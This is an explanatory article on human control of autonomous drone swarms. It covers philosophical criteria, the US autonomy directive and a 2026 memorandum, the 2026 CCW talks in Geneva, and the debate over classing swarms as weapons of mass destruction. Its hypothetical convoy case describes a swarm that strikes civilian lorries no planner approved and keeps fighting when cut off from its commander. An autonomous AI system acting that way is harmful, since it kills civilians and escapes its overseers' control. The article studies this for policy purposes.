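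In a 2018 article, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for meaningful human control. The "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The "tracing" condition requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand what the system can do and recognise their own responsibility for it. The swarm on the road fails the tracking condition because the presence of families in the lorries made no difference to what it did. It would fail even if the commander could have stopped it at any time. A swarm that had lost its communications link could meet both conditions if it reliably spared civilian vehicles and somebody who understood its limits had sent it.

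This account applies to people, machines and procedures together, so it covers orchestration software without a special rule. It is hard to tell whether a system meets the tracking condition before something goes wrong, because a swarm may respond to the right facts in every test and then miss them in conditions the testers did not anticipate.

Maaike Verbruggen, a researcher in Brussels, examined swarms in a 2019 paper, *The Question of Swarms Control*. Nobody can direct each member of a large swarm, so a person has to control the group as a whole, for instance through its command structure, its rules for dividing tasks, and the display that shows the commander what it is doing. On this view, the useful question about the convoy is whether a single order, such as "leave the northern half of the road alone", would have reached every drone and changed what it did. The commander would not have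 needed to know which drone was heading for which lorry. A decentralised swarm may make such an order harder to enforce, because drones cut off by jamming may never receive it.

Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who later co-wrote the UNIDIR study of swarms, argued that the debate focused too much on the operator and the last moment before a strike. In a conventional air force, intelligence officers, planners, lawyers and commanders make most of the important decisions before the aircraft takes off. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud may know little more about the target than its coordinates. If that pilot's work is acceptable, control must lie in the whole process of choosing and checking targets. In the convoy case, an investigator following Ekelhof's approach would examine the officer who reported the road clear and whoever decided that half an hour was a safe limit.

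This is a fair description of how armed forces work, but the comparison with a bomb is limited. Unlike a bomb, which goes to the place that planners approved, the swarm gave eight of its drones targets that no planner had considered. When dozens of people share control, it is also possible that each did a reasonable job and none could have saved the lorries.

The ICRC supports a ban on using an autonomous weapon if the user cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. That standard depends on the setting, so the same swarm could be lawful over an empty desert and unlawful over the road. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (ICRC, 2026) warns that users will probably not know who or what their weapons will strike, or when and where. The ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons triggered by the presence of people. This ban would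 not have protected the families, because the swarm was looking for trucks and did not detect people. The limit to objects that are military by nature would have done more to protect them.

Other writers think command is a better standard than control. Kate Devitt, an Australian researcher, proposes "meaningful human command" (2023), in which a commander writes instructions in advance, when there is time to think, much as a patient might list medical treatments to refuse. An instruction for the road could be to attack army trucks but withdraw if any other vehicle comes within 200 metres. Such instructions would still work if jamming cut the link, and they suit a swarm commander, who directs a group and doesn't steer its members.

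Drones cannot fill the gaps in such instructions as people can with simple orders like those given to the Normandy paratroopers, so the approach depends on somebody having thought of lorries in advance. The software must also recognise the vehicles that the instruction mentions.

These accounts place control in different parts of the system, which matters when one program directs several kinds of weapon. Suppose the software that runs the swarm also assigns targets to a battery of howitzers. The drones are all busy with eight lorries when a ninth appears, so the software assigns it to the howitzers. The drones would comply with a rule about individual vehicles, because each flew to the target it received, as a guided missile does. A rule about the swarm would cover the attacks on the first eight lorries but not the ninth, and only a rule about the software would cover all nine.

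### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

American policy avoids the word "control". The central requirement of Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023, is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". American officials have explained that people must take part in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but need not operate it by hand. The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, so a commander's initial judgement might satisfy the directive with no further human decision.

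The directive works mainly through procedure. Unless an exemption applies, senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before the Pentagon develops it and again before units receive it. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships or bases against saturation attacks, such as the Phalanx gun, are exempt. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Partly for this reason, Human Rights Watch (2023) considered the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

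Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt from the review. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The wording of an order can therefore decide whether a swarm needs a review. If a commander orders the swarm to destroy a particular ammunition column, a person has selected a specific group of targets, and the swarm looks semi-autonomous. If the order is to destroy any truck on the road until 10:30, the swarm selects the targets itself. The drones might behave identically in both cases. The directive does not settle whether trucks that join the column after the order become part of the selected group.

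A 2012 Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, quoted by FAS, listed causes of failure other than bad software, including human error, enemy cyber attacks and degraded communications. Swarms are especially exposed to degraded communications.

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and required a review every year after that. The update must ensure the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command. As far as public reporting shows, no new version had appeared by early December, although the Pentagon plans to open its Autonomous Warfare Command the following October. The Pentagon may have finished the update without releasing it. NDTV reports that the revised American targeting doctrine, which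 officials approved in April, became public only because Bloomberg obtained it.

The memorandum uses the term "controllability", not "human judgment", and defines it as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". This is stricter than the directive's standard in one respect, because judgment can take place entirely before launch, while monitoring and correcting a swarm requires a working link. A swarm that keeps fighting while jamming cuts it off from its commander would lose controllability until the link returned. The new directive could resolve this by requiring such a swarm to stop, or by accepting limits set before launch instead. The April doctrine suggests that officials are leaning toward the second option, since it says that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also calls for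 ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, or secretly change, an AI system that the armed forces depend on. The background is a dispute in which, as Broadband Breakfast reports, the AI company Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Hegseth insisted that the military be free to make any use of it that the Pentagon considered lawful, and Anthropic sued after the administration moved against it. Under the memorandum, a company supplying AI for a swarm could not keep a stop switch of its own. Commanders would not have to worry about a company halting an attack, but all the safeguards would depend on the armed forces' own rules.

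### Does the definition cover the software?

Bondar and Mande of CSIS think the update will matter only if it changes what counts as an autonomous weapon. They would extend the usual definition to "any agent", whether it is inside a munition or is the software that commands one. They argue that the present wording already describes a function, and that officials apply it mainly to the drone or missile out of habit. In the lorry example, the important decision was which drone would attack which vehicle. A program matched the 20 drones to the 20 vehicles, and a reviewer who examined only the drones would have missed that step.

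Bondar and Mande also write that the directive should cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill. This is much broader than their own definition, which leaves the scope of their proposal unclear. It would include a program that only recommends targets to a person, and perhaps one that decides which unit receives ammunition. If officials had to review all such programs, they would have less time for the software that launches attacks. Bondar and Mande do not want the wider definition to slow development. They urge the United States to start experimenting with autonomy now and to put the government in charge of the orchestration software.

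Tan, writing for the law and policy site Just Security in July 2026, argues for updating the definitions rather than overhauling them. Officials could keep the existing definition and add that "weapon system" includes any software that assigns targets to weapons. They could also explain whether a person who has selected a group of targets has also selected vehicles that join the group later. These two additions would remove most of the uncertainty in the convoy case without extending the directive to every program that contributes to an attack. They would not settle the harder question of how much judgement is appropriate.

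Diplomats at the United Nations have been working on wording that suits swarms better. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the experts meeting under the CCW (the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of one or more weapons and technological components. That description fits a swarm and the software that directs it, and would also fit the drones and howitzers together. The final version excludes cases in which the person planning or carrying out the attack determines the specific target and the timing, so diplomats in Geneva would have almost the same argument as the one over the lorries.

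### China, Russia, Ukraine and Britain

China has long proposed a ban so narrow that it would affect almost no swarm. Its 2018 working paper defined lethal autonomous weapons by five features, including that humans have no control throughout the mission, that the weapon cannot be stopped, and that it can evolve beyond what people expect. A swarm that its commander can recall would fall outside this definition, as would one that cannot receive a stop order but does not learn new behaviour on its own. China has been more open on procedure. In September 2026 its delegate supported continuing to develop rules within the CCW and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

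Russia accepts that human control matters but wants each state to decide what form it takes. At the same meeting, its delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. If each state decides for itself, Russia could describe the V2U groups over Ukraine as under human control because people choose the mission area and the order of targets, and other states would have no agreed standard for disputing that.

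Ukraine uses drones more intensively than almost any other country, yet it was among the states open to a new protocol. *Росія не зняла заперечень*, from the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна, reports that operators increasingly give tasks to groups of vehicles, while manufacturers expect a person to keep making the decision to strike. A rule requiring this would fit much of what Ukraine's coordinated groups already do. It would seriously limit Ukraine only if jamming forced drones to attack without a link to an operator.

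Britain opposes weapons that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their life cycle. This position, set out in its 2022 policy on military AI, allows the human involvement to come well before the attack. In Geneva, Britain favoured working within the CCW but resisted a binding treaty. Turkey went further in limiting what the diplomats had agreed. According to a UN transcript, its delegate told the final session of the expert talks that references to control and judgement set no new legal standard and do not require "constant direct human control" in every phase.

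### The Geneva conference

In September 2026 the CCW's expert group completed three years of work by agreeing on a set of "elements" for a future instrument. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report that draws on the conference's final document, describes them. Under them, states should use autonomous weapons within a responsible chain of human command and limit the kinds of target and the duration, area and scale of the operation. They should be able to stop or disable the weapon where feasible, and guard against overreliance on a machine's advice. Responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". Except for this last element, which concerns blame, the measures closely match the limits a commander can put on a swarm whose paths nobody can predict.

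Delegations removed several stronger provisions during the negotiations. In August, the ICRC regretted that the text no longer confined autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. According to Head Topics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*, the Dutch peace organisation PAX criticised the September version for omitting the July draft's requirements for predictability, reliability and traceability. РБК-Україна reports that American and Russian delegates, during about 15 hours of changes, removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified military targets before a strike. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

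An earlier draft also called for assurances that only a human could change a system's targets and mission settings. Human Rights Watch (2026) asked delegates to keep this provision. Swarm Forge's organisers want recognition software that can change mid-mission what it treats as a target. Under the provision, a person would have to order that change.

The review conference met from 16 November to the early hours of 21 November to decide what should happen next. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted to negotiate a treaty within a year. The United States wanted five years to prepare a non-binding document that states could revise as technology changed.

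| Proposal or decision | Result | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven countries | New binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference paper | New binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted | Instrument whose legal nature remains open | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

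The conference told the expert group to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus and to recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, explained that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". The experts must now write the instrument itself, not just list what it might contain. They will next meet from 1 to 5 March 2027. But any one of the convention's 128 parties can block the result, and a protocol would bind only the states that joined it.

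Accounts differ on who stopped the treaty. Khaama Press, summarising Reuters, names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises The Guardian, blames Russia first. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia deliberately used up time, while American delegates looked for a text everyone could accept. The Guardian also lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report, attributes the accusations against Russia and the United States to activists. The official final document does not name any objectors.

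Much of the disagreement disappears if opposing a treaty and obstructing the meeting are separated. The United States openly opposed binding rules in its own working paper. Russia opposed them too, and the evidence that it also delayed the conference is fairly strong, though it rests partly on unnamed diplomats. The final document records that states could not adopt an agenda or rules of procedure, or review how the existing protocols were working. The Insider's *Россия, США и другие военные державы заблокировали разработку обязательного договора ООН* reports that Russia held up the start by demanding limits on participation by the European Union and campaign groups. Germany is harder to place because its foreign ministry told the news site heise that it was ready to negotiate a binding protocol but would also accept other mandates.

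Reactions were just as divided. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and told A News that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC considered it a missed opportunity. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, told The Guardian that states could negotiate a treaty in 15 months.

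States can vote on the issue outside the CCW. On 29 October the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the convention's parties to move to negotiations on an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, and a state can support negotiating "an instrument" without supporting a binding treaty or a ban. In Geneva, only about 100 countries backed binding rules on a short timetable.

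That majority could write a treaty elsewhere, as other majorities did for landmines and cluster munitions. Austria argued in September that another round of discussion would resolve nothing. Critics argue that a treaty without the United States, Russia and China would restrict the countries that joined while their most likely opponents kept their swarms. Much depends on whether a treaty can influence states that refuse to join it. Supporters point to the CCW's ban on blinding lasers, which states adopted in 1995 before anyone had used such weapons in war. Swarms are a harder case because armies already use small ones, and a drone that needs a person's approval may look exactly like one that does not.

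### Weapons of mass destruction

In a 2020 paper for a US Air Force research centre, Zachary Kallenborn proposed classing armed swarms that attack with no human involvement as weapons of mass destruction, alongside nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. He argued that these swarms could kill on a similar scale and could not reliably tell civilians from soldiers. If states accepted this classification, they would have reason to extend the existing controls and taboo on weapons of mass destruction to such swarms.

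In 1948 a UN commission defined weapons of mass destruction to include future weapons comparable in destructive effect to atomic, radioactive, chemical or biological weapons. Drone swarms compare more closely with chemical weapons than with nuclear ones. Iraq's chemical attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988 killed up to 5,000 people. If half the drones in an attack each killed one person, 10,000 drones would kill as many. Russia's defence ministry claimed to have shot down more drones than that in November 2026, so the number is within reach for a large military, although those drones did not operate as a swarm or hunt individuals. The atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed perhaps 140,000 people, and killing that many at the same rate would take 280,000 drones.

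Critics can reply that conventional weapons have killed on this scale without anyone reclassifying them as weapons of mass destruction. American bombers killed roughly 100,000 people with incendiary bombs in one night over Tokyo in March 1945. A swarm can also be small and attack only tanks, while a nuclear weapon's effects cannot be limited in that way. Broadening the category could also weaken it. American criminal law already counts a grenade as a weapon of mass destruction, but this has not made grenades taboo.

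Coordination adds less to the danger than Kallenborn's focus on swarms might suggest. If 1,000 drones each picked one of 1,000 people at random, they would attack about 632 of them. Linked drones could attack all 1,000, but an attacker could make up most of the difference by sending more unlinked drones. The greater danger is that each drone finds its victim without a pilot. A massacre by soldiers needs many people willing to shoot, and some may refuse, but one commander could order the same massacre with autonomous drones, linked or not.

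That is a good reason to restrict autonomous weapons that target people, and the ICRC's proposed ban would do so directly. It would apply to a single drone as well as to a swarm of thousands, and no one would have to decide how many deaths make something a weapon of mass destruction.
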